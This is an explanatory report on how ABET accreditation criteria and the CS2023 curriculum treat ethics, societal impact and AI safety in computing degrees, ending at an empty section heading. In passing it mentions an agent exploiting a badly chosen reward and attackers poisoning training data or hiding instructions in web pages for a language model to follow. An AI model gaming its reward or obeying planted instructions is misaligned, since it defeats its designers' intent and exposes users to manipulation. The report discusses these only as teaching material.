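# What accreditation standards and model computing curricula require on ethics, societal impact and AI safety

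## How accreditation and model curricula shape a computing degree

Accreditation criteria and model curricula both shape what students learn in a computing degree. Accreditation is the formal approval of a degree program by an outside body that checks it against published criteria. ABET, a US-based organization, accredits programs in computing, engineering, engineering technology and applied science in many countries. A model curriculum is a professional society's recommendation of what a degree should teach, which departments use as a template when they design or revise their courses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society (IEEE-CS) wrote CS2023, the current model curriculum for undergraduate computer science, jointly with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

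An accreditor such as ABET can refuse to approve a degree program, while the societies that publish model curricula can only make recommendations, which a department can ignore without formal penalty. Both ABET and the societies ask for some teaching on ethics and on the effects of computing on society. Whether they also ask for teaching on AI safety is a newer and less settled question. AI safety is the study and practice of preventing harm from the failure, misuse or loss of control of AI systems.

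### ABET and the power to refuse

Accreditation in the United States is voluntary and non-governmental. Under its *Accreditation Policy and Procedure Manual* (2026), ABET reviews a program only when the university requests it in writing. Universities face pressure to do so because many licensing and certifying bodies accept only graduates of accredited programs. ABET accredits individual degree programs, not whole departments or universities.

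The department first writes a self-study report on how the program meets each criterion. A team of volunteers, usually a chair and one evaluator for each program, then spends about three days on campus interviewing students and staff and reading graded student work. The team can report three kinds of shortcoming. A deficiency means the program fails a criterion. A weakness means the program meets a criterion, but not strongly enough to protect the quality of the degree. A concern means the program meets a criterion now but might not continue to do so.

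A program with no deficiencies or weaknesses has its next full review after six years. A program with a weakness must usually submit a report or receive another visit after two years. If an accredited program has a deficiency, ABET orders it to show cause why it should stay accredited, and the university has 60 days to tell students and faculty the reasons. ABET cannot issue that order twice in a row for the same deficiency, so a department that doesn't fix it faces a decision not to accredit.

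Four commissions carry out this work. Two of them matter for computing degrees: the Computing Accreditation Commission (CAC) and the Engineering Accreditation Commission (EAC), which reviews degrees with "engineering" in their names. Each has eight general criteria that every bachelor's program under it must meet. Five are identical across all four commissions. Each commission writes its own version of the other three, which cover student outcomes, curriculum and faculty. The requirements on ethics and society are in the outcomes and curriculum criteria, so they can differ between a computer science degree and a computer engineering degree at the same university.

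Program criteria add requirements for particular subjects, and which criteria apply depends mostly on the degree's name. Missouri University of Science and Technology plans to open a bachelor's degree in artificial intelligence in the fall of 2027, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Missouri S&T will soon offer the state's first undergraduate degree* (2026). If the university sought ABET accreditation, a degree with that name would have to meet the program criteria for AI and machine learning that ABET has been preparing. A computer science degree with many of the same courses would not. ABET also reviews a program only once it has a graduate, so a new four-year degree starting in 2027 would normally have to wait until about 2031.

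### Topics and outcomes

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) sets requirements for both curriculum topics and student outcomes. A program must cover the topics listed in Criterion 5, in any course it chooses, and give evaluators evidence of the coverage. The student outcomes in Criterion 3 describe what students should know or be able to do by graduation. Criterion 4 requires the department to assess regularly, through a documented process, how far students attain each outcome, and to use the results to improve the program.

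The CAC's general criteria list the societal impact of computing as a topic and ethical judgment as a student outcome. A department could try to satisfy the topic requirement with a couple of lectures and no exam questions, but that would not be enough for the outcome, because evaluators also look for evidence that students attained it. The department chooses how to assess the outcome, and ABET sets no pass rate.

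### How a criterion changes

ABET is a federation of more than two dozen professional societies and assigns one of them to lead each subject. CSAB, the member society for computing, already led computer science, cybersecurity, data science and several related subjects when ABET added AI and machine learning to its list in October 2024, as CSAB reported. A lead society normally drafts new program criteria, asks affected departments for their views, collects endorsements and sends the text to the commission for a vote. The commission's criteria committee drafts general criteria.

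A draft that passes goes to the Area Delegation, the part of ABET's Board of Delegates that decides on one commission's criteria. The Delegation releases the draft for public comment. ABET requires at least 180 days for comment on a substantive change, and recent computing proposals have had about a year. ABET's *Proposed Changes* page lists the drafts open for comment. When the comment period ends, the commission considers the comments and votes again, and then the Delegation takes the final vote. ABET can make substantive changes in response to comments without opening a second round, so the final text may differ from the draft the public saw.

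The AI and machine learning criteria have gone through most of these steps. The Computing Area Delegation released CSAB's draft on October 24, 2025, and took comments until June 15, 2026. The CAC approved a revised text in July. CSAB (2026) listed the final vote as scheduled for November 6, 2026, with the criteria to be used from fall 2027. On that schedule, the process takes three years from CSAB's appointment to the first review under the new criteria.

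In July 2026, the CAC approved for comment a proposal to add the "responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the general criteria for all computing programs. CSAB (2026) expects no final action before ABET's governance meeting in fall 2027.

The six-year review cycle adds further delay. A program that passes its review in fall 2026 may have until 2032 to meet a criterion first used in fall 2027. Departments can adapt sooner, and some will, but ABET has little power to make them.

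### CS2023 and its hours

ACM and its partners revise their computer science curriculum about once a decade. CS2023 replaced the 2013 edition, which followed a 2001 edition and an interim revision in 2008. According to ACM's *World's Leading Technology Associations Publish Comprehensive Curricular Guidelines for Computer Science* (2024), a steering committee of 17 people from universities and industry began in 2021 by surveying 427 academic and 865 industry respondents, and each member then led the drafting of one subject. AAAI joined as a partner because of the growth of AI, but the survey predates ChatGPT, and the finished document appeared in June 2024. The associations intend to update the online version more often than every ten years, which would make a considerable difference for material on AI.

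ACM's *Introduction to Knowledge Model* sets out the structure. CS2023 has 17 knowledge areas, broad subjects such as Operating Systems, Security, and Artificial Intelligence. Each area divides into knowledge units, and each unit consists of topics and illustrative learning outcomes. Every topic has one of three ranks:

- CS Core topics are those that every computer science graduate must know.
- KA Core topics (KA for knowledge area) are for study in greater depth. A department picks the areas in which it wants to go deep and may teach the KA Core of other areas thinly or not at all.
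- Non-core topics are electives.

A topic's rank in CS2023 matters more than its inclusion. If a department has not chosen to concentrate on AI, its students can graduate from a program that follows CS2023 faithfully without encountering the AI topics ranked as KA Core.

CS2023 measures minimum coverage in core hours. A core hour is one hour of classroom instruction, whatever the teaching method, and excludes homework. The CS Core totals 270 hours, which is slightly less than seven courses at ACM's assumed length of about 40 hours each. A degree might contain 8 to 16 computer science courses. Mathematics and statistics take 55 of the core hours and introductory software development takes 43. The Society, Ethics, and the Profession area has 18, Artificial Intelligence has 12 and Security has 6.

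These hours are scarce. The recommended core grew from 280 hours in 2001 to 290 in 2008 and 308 in 2013, and the committees worried that small departments could not fit it all in. The 2013 edition gave some relief by setting a minimum of about 279 hours, made up of all 165 first-tier hours and 80 percent of the 143 second-tier hours. The 270 hours in CS2023 are a small cut from that minimum. More time for a new topic in the CS Core must come from another topic unless the associations agree to raise the total again.

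ACM expects every computer science curriculum to include all 270 hours, but it calls its suggested courses "suggestive, not prescriptive" and does not send reviewers to check what programs teach.

### How criteria draw on model curricula

A model curriculum's recommendations can become requirements when an accreditor adopts their content. ABET requires computer science programs to cover "algorithms and complexity" and to give students some exposure to "information management", "architecture and organization", "networking and communication" and a few other subjects. All four phrases were names of knowledge areas in the 2013 model curriculum. CS2023 has since renamed two of them, but ABET's criteria for 2026–27 still use the old names.

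Accreditation criteria and model curricula have more recently begun to overlap on "professional dispositions", the attitudes and habits that employers want. CS2023 lists them for every knowledge area. ABET has added the term to its general criteria as part of a required project, effective fall 2026. CSAB defines them as "behaviors desired in the workplace", and ACM's definition ends in almost the same words.

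ABET may have borrowed from the model curricula, since its criteria share their vocabulary, but the criteria cite no model curriculum as a source. If it did borrow, it was selective. The 2013 curriculum had a knowledge area for AI, called Intelligent Systems, with ten second-tier hours, but ABET's computer science criteria do not mention AI. A recommendation on AI safety in CS2023 would therefore become part of accreditation only if CSAB or the CAC wrote it into the criteria.

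### Three kinds of content

Standards for computing degrees use words such as "ethics" and "responsible" loosely, and at least three different kinds of teaching can shelter under them.

Professional ethics concerns the duties of the person doing the work. A typical class might discuss a programmer who finds, days before a release, that the product exposes patients' medical records. Students could then consider what duties she has to her employer, the patients and the public under a professional code of conduct.

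Societal impact covers what computing does to people and institutions, whether or not anyone has behaved badly. For example, students might study how résumé-screening software changes which applicants get interviews.

AI safety has a larger technical part than ethics or societal impact. A class could train a small agent on a badly chosen reward, see its score rise while it fails to do the intended task, and then try to fix the reward. This is an exercise in alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

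These topics overlap. For example, résumé-screening software that fails on one group of applicants is both a societal problem and an unreliable system. But a student can do well in the medical records case without learning anything about how AI systems fail, or repair the reward without having read a code of conduct.

ABET's recent drafts don't clearly separate ethics, societal impact and AI safety. In CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" is one of seven fundamental topics for AI degrees. A department could cover it with lectures on data protection, codes of conduct and fairness, or spend most of the time on alignment and monitoring. The same document proposes defining professional responsibilities as obligations to individuals, organizations, society and the environment, expressed through codes of ethics, which makes societal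 impact part of professional ethics. The "responsible use" wording for all computing degrees appears alongside techniques, skills and tools, so it seems to be mainly about how graduates work with AI tools and much less about how they build safe systems.

### Four questions for any standard

Four questions separate a standard that puts AI safety in front of every student from one that merely leaves room for it.

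A standard or curriculum may use a broad label like "responsible AI" without naming AI safety or a recognizable part of it, such as alignment or robustness. A department can then teach AI safety, but an evaluator has little ground for complaint if it doesn't.

Content in ABET's general criteria is required of every student, while content in its program criteria is required only for degrees with certain names. In CS2023, the topics required of every student are those in the CS Core.

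CS2023 assigns core hours to each knowledge unit, so a reader can estimate how much time a topic should get. ABET's general criteria require at least 30 semester credit hours of computing but do not divide them among the required topics, so a program might cover one of those topics in a whole course or in a single week.

Nobody inspects whether a department follows CS2023. ABET's evaluators do inspect programs, at intervals of up to six years, and they ask for more evidence on outcomes than on topics. ABET publishes whether a program is accredited but keeps its correspondence with the university confidential, so prospective students and employers cannot learn from ABET what the evaluators thought of a program's ethics teaching.

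## ABET's ethics and societal impact requirements for all computing and engineering degrees

ABET has two general requirements on ethics and society for computing degrees, an outcome on ethical judgment and a topic on societal impact, and both leave departments a great deal of freedom. The engineering commission's criteria, which cover software and computer engineering, are worded differently and give more weight to public safety. Neither commission's general criteria currently mention AI.

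### Outcome 4 and professional responsibilities

ABET's 2026–27 computing criteria list five outcomes that every program must adopt. Under the fourth, graduates must recognize their professional responsibilities and make "informed judgments" about computing work that rest on legal and ethical principles. A student must therefore be able to notice a duty, such as telling a client about a flaw in its payroll system, and decide what to do about it for reasons she can defend.

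The program must publish this outcome. To assess it, the program may sample its students, so it can satisfy the evaluators without testing every graduate on ethics. It may also combine direct evidence, such as exam answers, with indirect evidence, such as surveys.

ABET leaves almost everything else to the department. It does not name a code of conduct, a body of law or a theory of ethics, and it does not currently define "professional responsibilities". A department could teach the outcome through a philosophy course, a unit on copyright and data protection, or case discussions inside a software project, none of which need involve AI. It could also teach the whole outcome through AI cases, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice or a manager who wants to skip testing before a release. ABET's evaluators would have no reason to object to either approach.

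ABET uses the same wording for its outcome on ethical judgment at every level, from two-year associate degrees to master's degrees in computing. The technical outcomes get harder with each level. For example, an associate graduate analyzes a "broadly defined problem", while a bachelor's graduate analyzes a complex one.

### The topic on local and global impacts

The societal topic in Criterion 5 is the "local and global impacts of computing solutions on individuals, organizations, and society". The department decides how to divide a minimum of 30 semester credit hours among this topic, security and privacy, a comprehensive project, and the techniques, skills and tools of computing practice. A credit hour is usually one hour of class a week for a semester, so the minimum is about ten courses.

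The 30 hours must provide "up-to-date" coverage. An evaluator might reasonably cite that word to fault a program whose classes on social impact cover social media but not AI. It would be weak grounds for requiring AI safety, because a class on job losses or AI-generated misinformation would bring the social impact material up to date without any technical material on how AI systems fail.

The computing criteria also don't require programs to connect the impacts topic to outcome 4, which covers ethical judgment. A department could teach impacts as facts about, say, automation and employment, then assess outcome 4 with a case on software piracy. Its students would never have to weigh a system's effects on society in deciding whether to build it. The engineering criteria make it harder to separate the two.

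### Public safety in the engineering criteria

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs* (2025) apply to degrees in software, computer, cybersecurity and robotics engineering, among many others. CSAB is the lead society for both software engineering and computer science, although the two degrees fall under different general criteria.

| | Computing | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Design outcome | Solutions must meet a given set of computing requirements | Solutions must meet specified needs, with consideration of public health, safety and welfare and of wider social and environmental factors |
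| Ethics outcome | Judgments rest on legal and ethical principles | Judgments must consider impact in global, economic, environmental and societal contexts |
| Societal impact | A separate curriculum topic | Part of the two outcomes above, with no separate topic |
| Law | Part of the ethics outcome | Among the examples of design constraints |

ABET's engineering and computing criteria differ most in their design outcomes. Engineering students must consider public health, safety and welfare when they design something, whereas computing students must design, implement and evaluate a solution that meets "a given set of computing requirements". If those requirements don't include safety, a computing student can ignore it and still satisfy the outcome.

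This matters for AI because a system can meet its stated requirements and still do harm. Suppose a computer science graduate and a software engineering graduate of the same university join a team building a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The model is required to agree with nurses' past decisions 95 percent of the time. It does, but it also underrates chest pain in women, as the nurses did, and it becomes unreliable when the hospital changes its intake form. The software engineer's degree should have given her practice in treating public safety as part of a design problem. The computer scientist has studied professional duties and societal impacts, but her program could have assessed her designs only against the requirements she was given.

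ABET's definition of a complex engineering problem suits AI work quite well. Such a problem may lack an obvious solution, fall outside current standards and codes, or have significant consequences in many settings. ABET's definition of engineering design also includes considering risks and trade-offs.

The engineering criteria require only "consideration" of public safety, which a student might show with a paragraph in a design report. The design could be an elevator controller with no machine learning in it. The general engineering criteria do not cover robustness, monitoring a system after release or alignment, so a software engineer can graduate knowing that safety matters but not how to test a model for it. A computing department is free to treat public safety as one of the "ethical principles" in outcome 4, and many codes of ethics would support that reading. The engineering wording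 gives teachers a clearer basis for including AI safety, but ABET does not require them to teach it.

### How the lists of outcomes became shorter

The present outcomes developed from Engineering Criteria 2000, which ABET adopted in the late 1990s. These criteria shifted the emphasis of accreditation from what departments taught to what students learned. They listed eleven outcomes, (a) to (k), including an understanding of professional and ethical responsibility and the broad education needed to understand the impact of engineering on society. Later editions added ethics, health and safety to a list of realistic constraints on design.

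The computing commission later adopted nine outcomes of its own, (a) to (i). They included an understanding of professional, ethical, legal, security and social issues, and an ability to analyze the local and global impact of computing.

Both commissions applied shorter lists of student outcomes starting with the 2019–20 review cycle. The engineering commission cut its outcomes from eleven to seven. It merged societal impact into the outcomes on design and ethics, and it required students to consider health and safety in design, where the old list had mentioned them only as examples of constraints. The computing commission cut its outcomes from nine to five. It dropped the outcome on analyzing impact and put nearly the same words into Criterion 5 as a topic, so a computing program must now cover the impacts of computing but no longer has to show that its students can analyze them.

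The ethics outcome in computing became more demanding in one respect, since students must now make judgments, not just understand the issues. The wording has since been stable, with Outcome 4 and the impacts topic identical in ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2024* and the two editions that followed.

### The addition and removal of diversity language

ABET's most ambitious recent addition to the social content of its criteria, a requirement on diversity, equity and inclusion, lasted less than four months. The engineering commission began work on it in 2019, according to *Civil Engineering Program Implementation of Proposed ABET EAC Criterion 5* (Morse, Saviz and Delatte, 2025). The Engineering Area Delegation approved draft wording in October 2022, and programs due for review in the next two cycles could join a voluntary pilot. The Delegation gave final approval in October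 2024. From 2025–26, every engineering program would have had to include content that "ensures awareness of diversity, equity, and inclusion", in keeping with its institution's mission.

In the same month, ABET (2024) announced similar requirements for engineering technology and for applied and natural science. The computing commission's version, which added accessibility to the list, was still at the public comment stage.

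On January 20, 2025, a presidential executive order directed the US government to end its own diversity programs. ABET's Board of Directors met in closed session on February 3. Morse and colleagues, citing ABET's February 4 letter, report that the board voted to remove the sections on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility from all criteria, close public comment on pending drafts, and tell the commissions not to act on such criteria in reviews from the 2024–25 cycle onward. The letter referred to the challenges facing institutions, programs and industry partners.

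ABET removed little from its computing criteria, because no diversity topic had yet taken effect in the curriculum criterion. The 2024–25 edition referred to ABET's definitions of the diversity terms and required computing facilities to be "accessible". ABET dropped both provisions in the 2025–26 edition. It kept a new requirement to foster a "respectful environment", which it had approved in the same round of changes.

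ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Engineering Programs, 2025*, the edition for 2025–26, did not list accessibility as an example of a design constraint or "diverse groups of stakeholders" as a feature of a complex problem. The 2026–27 edition includes both. It also defines a respectful environment as "inclusive", a word that the computing edition for the same year does not include. ABET may have restored this language deliberately, or an editor may have worked from an older file.

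The engineering commission spent five years discussing, piloting and approving its diversity wording, and the board removed it in one meeting without asking for public comment. If AI safety became as politically contested as diversity programs did, the board could remove an AI requirement just as quickly.

Departments also struggled with how brief the diversity requirement was. In the fall of 2024, before the requirement was removed, Morse and colleagues surveyed about 260 civil engineering department heads and received 44 responses, probably from the more interested departments. About 80 percent of respondents said diversity content was of medium or high importance to their program, but only 23 percent thought it would be easy to add. Many asked for examples of what would count as compliance. The computing commission's new wording on AI is even shorter and could leave departments with the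 same question.

### ABET's statement on AI

ABET has published a statement on AI, but most of it concerns how accreditation is run. ABET describes its subject as the use of AI to support quality assurance "rather than within curricular content or student outcomes". A department may use AI to gather information for a review, analyze its assessment data and organize its documents, as long as qualified people check the results. The department should also acknowledge using AI. ABET bars its own evaluators from letting AI replace human judgment at any point in a review. It declines to tell universities how to govern AI or use it in teaching.

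In its only sentence on what students should learn about AI, ABET notes that its commissions may add AI topics to the general or program criteria where these suit the discipline. Anyone who wants ABET to require AI safety therefore has to get it into the criteria. Until then, ABET's general rules cover a department's use of AI to analyze its ethics assessments more fully than they cover whether the assessed students learned anything about AI.

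### "Responsible use of artificial intelligence"

In CSAB's text of the computing commission's July 2026 proposal, the words "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" come directly after "Techniques, skills, and tools" in the first topic of Criterion 5.

That position puts responsible use among the practical skills of computing, alongside debugging and version control. A class on it might teach students to check code from an AI assistant before merging it, to keep a client's data out of public chatbots and to disclose when AI has done part of the work. These skills are worth having, but a student could learn them thoroughly without learning how to test whether a model she trained behaves safely.

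The commission could have put AI elsewhere. Adding AI to the impacts topic would have required every program to cover AI's effects on people. A separate topic on designing and evaluating AI systems would have reached the students who go on to build them. ABET also uses the phrase "responsible use" in its statement on AI, where it means keeping people in charge of AI tools. Different groups wrote the two texts, so the shared phrase is only suggestive.

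Responsible use could also be read more broadly to include testing a product for harmful outputs, since a developer who builds on a commercial language model is using AI too. CSAB's draft defines neither "responsible" nor "use", so a department could defend either reading. Most departments seem likely to choose the narrow one because it takes less time and almost any member of staff can teach it. Because the phrase is part of a topic, programs would not have to assess what students had learned.

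The proposal would also miss many of the people who build AI systems, because it applies only to programs under the computing commission. Computer science students would have to learn about the responsible use of AI, but software engineering students, whose programs fall under the engineering commission, might not. The engineering commission has a pending change to its own Criterion 5, but that change deals with mathematics and science courses that students take before they enter a program.

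The July 2026 draft of ABET's program criteria for computer science leaves out AI. An earlier draft would have required "substantial coverage" of AI and software engineering, but CSAB's board voted on February 1, 2025, after reading the public feedback, not to advance it. CSAB has since confirmed that those changes will not take effect. If ABET adopts both of the current drafts, an accredited computer science program will have to teach the responsible use of AI but not how AI works.

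### A definition of professional responsibilities

The proposed definition of professional responsibilities could matter more than the wording on AI, because the phrase appears in outcome 4, which programs must assess. CSAB's draft refers to "established codes of professional ethics and conduct", so a department that now assesses the outcome only with cases about loyalty to an employer would have to use a wider range of cases. The draft would also add the environment to the general computing criteria, where the impacts topic now mentions only individuals, organizations and society.

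Codes of ethics would also bring public safety into the computing outcome. The American Society of Civil Engineers' code, which Morse and colleagues discuss, ranks society above clients and employers and begins with the duty to protect the public's health, safety and welfare. ACM's code, last revised in 2018, is closer to the work of computing graduates and calls for extraordinary care in identifying and reducing the risks of machine learning systems. A program that used ACM's code to teach outcome 4 would give every student a professional reason to care about AI safety.

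Under the draft, Outcome 4 would still be about recognizing responsibilities and making judgments, and would not give students the means to act on them. A student could cite the right clause of a code, conclude that a model needs more testing before release, and not know what tests to run. The draft also doesn't specify which codes count as established, so a department could choose one that predates modern machine learning. Another drawback of tying responsibilities to codes is that professional societies revise them slowly, and a new kind of AI system may create duties that no code yet describes.

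A third proposal would add to the requirements for faculty, who as a group must currently have the breadth and depth to cover the whole curriculum. Under the draft, they would also need the responsibility and authority to develop, update and assess it, and those mainly in charge of it would have to be qualified by education, professional preparation or experience. This might help a department keep material on AI current, but ABET would not require any faculty member to have a background in ethics or AI safety.

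The Computing Area Delegation plans to decide on November 6, 2026, whether to release the three proposals for a year of public comment. The computing changes that the Delegation approved in October 2025 took effect in fall 2026. If the final vote on the new proposals comes in fall 2027, as CSAB expects, and they follow the same schedule, the first reviews under the new wording would take place in fall 2028.

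## ABET's new criteria for degrees in AI and machine learning

ABET's program criteria for AI and machine learning are about a year ahead of its proposal on the responsible use of AI, and they cover the students most likely to build AI systems for a living. The criteria require "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" but do not mention robustness, alignment or AI safety, so a department could meet them with a full course on AI safety or with almost no teaching on it.

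### The route to a final vote

CSAB took on these degrees in October 2024, and soon afterward it still had no date for finishing the criteria. A year later it announced a year of review and comment on its draft, but ABET closed the comment period after just under eight months. The computing commission approved a revised text in July 2026.

That approval is the last confirmed step. CSAB listed the Computing Area Delegation's final vote for November 6, 2026, but no result could be found. CSAB expected the Delegation to agree, and if it did, ABET will use the criteria from fall 2027. Until then, an AI degree under the computing commission must meet only the general criteria.

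### What an AI degree would have to contain

The criteria cover bachelor's programs in computing with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or similar terms in their titles. They add one student outcome to the five that every computing program must adopt. Under this added outcome, graduates must be able to use what they have learned about AI to "design, implement, and evaluate AI-based solutions" to complex problems.

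The main curriculum requirement is at least 42 semester credit hours of AI and computing, or about 14 courses. In the text that CSAB published in July, those hours must cover seven fundamental topics:

- (a) the basic ideas of AI, for example how a program represents knowledge, reasons and searches for a solution
- (b) programming, with algorithms and data structures
- (c) the engineering of data and knowledge
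- (d) machine learning, of which deep learning must be a part
- (e) how to design and implement AI solutions
- (f) the architecture and infrastructure of AI systems, with their operations and workflows
- (g) secure, ethical and responsible AI

The program must also teach advanced topics that build on these seven, and at least one application area for AI, such as medicine or finance. It needs a further 9 credit hours of mathematics and statistics, which must include statistical inference and modeling, linear algebra, probability and optimization. That is surprisingly little for a mathematical subject, given that ABET requires 15 hours in a computer science degree, although those must include discrete mathematics, which is not on the AI list.

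ABET does not divide the 42 hours among the topics. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2026* lets departments choose which courses cover the required topics, so topic (g) could be taught in its own course or as part of several others.

### What changed between the drafts

For most proposals in its July document, CSAB showed additions in gold and struck out deletions. It didn't mark changes in the AI criteria, so readers have to compare them with CSAB's October 2025 draft to see what changed.

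| | October 2025 draft | July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Student outcome | Design and implement AI-based solutions | Design, implement and evaluate AI-based solutions |
| The 42 credit hours | AI coursework | AI and computing coursework |
| Topic (f) | AI system architecture and infrastructure | AI system architecture, infrastructure, AI/MLOps and workflows |
| Topic (g) | Ethics and responsible AI | Secure, ethical, and responsible AI |
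| Project | A major project drawing on earlier coursework | No separate requirement |
| Mathematics and statistics | Data visualization on the list | Data visualization removed |

CSAB left the rest of the draft unchanged, including a misprint in the line on application areas. It had promised to review all the feedback and adjust the draft accordingly, but neither its July document nor the accompanying announcement gives a reason for any of the changes.

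Removing the major project makes little practical difference, because an AI degree must still include the comprehensive project in the general criteria.

The addition of "evaluate" matters more, because a program has to assess its student outcomes. Under the October draft, a student could have met this outcome by building an AI system that ran. Under the July text, she also has to show that she can judge how well it works. ABET does not specify which qualities she should judge. The easiest choice is accuracy on a test set (examples kept back from training), which most AI courses already teach. If a department also asked her to look for the conditions in which the system fails, "evaluate" would become the part of the criteria most useful for teaching AI safety.

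The general criteria already require security and privacy in computing, but a department can teach those through passwords, encryption and network attacks. The word "secure" in topic (g) ties security to AI, which has some weaknesses of its own. For example, an attacker can corrupt a model's training data or hide instructions in a web page that a language model will later read and follow. Defending against such attacks overlaps with AI safety but doesn't cover failures that happen without an attacker, such as a medical model that stops working when a hospital buys new equipment.

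The new wording of topic (f) could bring in some of that missing material through MLOps (machine learning operations), the work of releasing a model, monitoring its performance in use and updating it. Monitoring is part of AI safety on most definitions, and a good MLOps class would teach students to notice when a model's accuracy has slipped since release. But a class that covered only how to move models onto servers quickly would also satisfy the wording.

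### Two programs under topic (g)

Suppose two universities, Alder and Birch, open AI degrees that differ in one course. Alder covers topic (g) in two lectures of its senior machine learning course, one on fairness in lending models and one on the privacy of training data. Birch requires a three-credit course on robustness, evaluation and alignment, in which students test models on unfamiliar data, design tests for dangerous behavior and fix an agent that has learned to exploit a badly chosen reward. Alder uses those three credits for a second course in computer vision.

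With 15-week semesters, 42 credit hours come to about 630 hours of class. Alder spends 2 of those hours (0.3 percent) on topic (g), while Birch spends 45 (7 percent).

The difference would show in the students' work. In each program, a student builds a model that detects signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Alder's student removes the patients' names, measures the model's accuracy on a test set and checks that it is about the same for men and women. Birch's student does all of this and then tries photographs from a different make of camera. She finds that the model misses a third of the cases in these photographs, though its confidence scores are as high as before. She recommends that the clinic not use it until someone fixes the problem.

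An ABET evaluator visiting both programs would first ask for evidence that each covers topic (g). Alder would provide slides for two lectures and Birch would provide a syllabus, and both would have covered something that fits the topic's wording. For the new outcome, both could show projects in which students designed, implemented and evaluated an AI system. Birch's safety course might count toward the advanced topics, but Alder's second course in computer vision would too.

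Alder is most open to criticism over the word "secure", because neither of its lectures covers attacks on AI systems. The evaluator could reasonably ask where students learn about these attacks, which she had no basis for asking under the October draft. Alder could argue that privacy is a kind of security or add a third lecture, but neither would teach its students about unfamiliar cameras.

If Birch's safety course is entirely technical, the evaluator could ask where students learn about "ethical" AI, because the criteria use that word but not "robustness" or "alignment". Birch would probably point to its teaching for the general outcome on ethical judgment, and the evaluator would probably accept that. Even so, the criteria give her a firmer basis for questioning a safety course that leaves out ethics than for questioning an ethics lecture that leaves out safety.

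An evaluator might also think two lectures are too few, and a demanding one might report that as a weakness. Alder would reply, probably successfully, that ABET sets no minimum for any of the seven topics and that its lectures cover two subjects most people would recognize as responsible AI. The evaluator would see that Birch teaches more AI safety, but she could not hold Alder to the same standard unless ABET named some part of AI safety in the topic.

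### Two real degrees

Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) opened a bachelor's degree in AI in fall 2026. Judging by its published description, the degree falls somewhere between Alder and Birch. RIT (2026) lists the security of AI among its core subjects, alongside large language models, reinforcement learning and optimization. Ethics is part of a first-year course that also covers the history of the field, data and the main algorithms. Students can take policy and law as an elective. A senior associate dean says students will learn to assess the "accuracy and validity" of an AI solution.

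As described, RIT's degree would fit both "secure" and "evaluate", but RIT announced it in March 2026, four months before the computing commission approved either word. In its ethics teaching, RIT wants students to consider the impact of AI in "global, environmental, and societal contexts". This aim is very close to ABET's ethics outcome for engineers, although the degree's name would put it under the computing commission.

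According to St. Louis Public Radio, Missouri University of Science and Technology's planned degree will combine computer science, mathematics, data science and ethics with specialized AI courses, and students will learn about responsible AI practices and how new technologies affect society. The university also plans to teach some neuroscience.

Neither description mentions robustness or alignment. The descriptions come from announcements, and both universities may teach more about AI safety than they advertise. But an applicant comparing the two degrees couldn't tell whether they do, even if ABET approved them under the July text.

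### What AI majors required in early 2026

The best evidence on how AI degrees treated ethics before the new criteria is *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US undergraduate programs in spring 2026. Its software searched the web for university sites and used a language model to pick out the pages of computing departments. About a third of the links it first identified were wrong, so people checked and corrected them. A second tool collected each program's name, type and required courses, and the team checked the type of every program by hand before putting it on a public map.

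The survey covered 569 four-year institutions, which produce 86 percent of US computer science graduates. Of these institutions, 249 had at least one AI program in a computing department. By April 2026 the team had found 73 AI majors and 89 AI minors, and it analyzed the 66 majors and 87 minors whose complete requirements were public.

It found that 25 of the 66 majors (37.9 percent) and 21 of the 87 minors (24.1 percent) require a course on the ethics of AI. Far more majors require a general AI course (92 percent) or a machine learning course (77 percent). But deep learning and natural language processing are each required by slightly more than a third of majors, about the same share as ethics. Departments therefore do not seem to single ethics out for neglect, since they agree on very little beyond the general AI and machine learning courses.

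Muzny and colleagues sorted AI courses into 13 categories, none of them specifically for safety. The closest was "Responsible/Ethical AI". They might have put Birch's course there or under miscellaneous AI. Some of the 25 majors with an ethics course may therefore require a good deal of AI safety and others none, but the published figures don't show which.

The figures probably understate how many majors include some ethics, because they leave out ethics taught inside other courses. For example, the survey would most likely have classed RIT's first-year course as introductory AI, since ethics is only one of its subjects.

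The survey's credit totals also show why the change from "AI coursework" to "AI and computing coursework" mattered. Adjusted to a 120-credit degree, the average major has about 18 credits of required AI courses and 10 of AI electives, for a total of 28, far below 42. The October draft listed programming and algorithms among its topics, so evaluators might have counted ordinary computing courses, but a literal reading would have excluded most of them. The July text expressly allows these courses, which add another 19 credits and bring the average major to about 47.

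The majors range from 36 to about 107 credits, including supporting courses in mathematics and science. ABET's two minimums for AI degrees add up to 51 credits, so a department with a 36-credit major would have to enlarge it before seeking accreditation. It would have to add far more computing and mathematics than ethics.

### Which programs the criteria would reach

The new criteria are unlikely to change the share of majors that require an ethics course by much. The 41 majors without one would only have to show that they teach topic (g) somewhere, and for many of them a few lectures would be enough. This may especially suit small departments. Muzny and colleagues found AI majors at 17 institutions with fewer than 25 computer science graduates a year. A department that small may have no one who could teach a course like Birch's, but almost any lecturer could prepare two classes on fairness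 and privacy.

Many AI students will be in programs that the criteria don't cover. The survey found 118 AI concentrations (specialized tracks within a broader degree), more than either majors or minors. A computer science degree with an AI concentration usually keeps its title, so ABET would normally review it as computer science. ABET does not accredit minors. Muzny and colleagues suggest that concentrations are popular because a department can add one inside an existing degree, whereas a new degree can take a year or two to get through university approval.

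The new criteria can also exclude an AI degree because of its name. A degree called "artificial intelligence engineering" would normally come under ABET's engineering commission, but CSAB wrote the criteria for computing programs, and ABET lists no engineering equivalent among the changes open for comment. Students on such a degree would have to consider public safety in their designs, as all engineering students must, but ABET would not require them to study secure, ethical or responsible AI.

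Even among AI majors, few will have existed long enough for a review in 2027, because ABET waits until a program has a graduate. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford University count of 19 US universities that offered bachelor's degrees in AI as of 2023, with a combined 104 graduates. Their own map showed 62 majors at the end of January 2026 and 73 by April. Most of these departments are designing their courses before ABET can evaluate them under the new criteria, and some will have taught topic (g) in their own way for several years before the first visit.

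## The Society, Ethics, and the Profession area of CS2023

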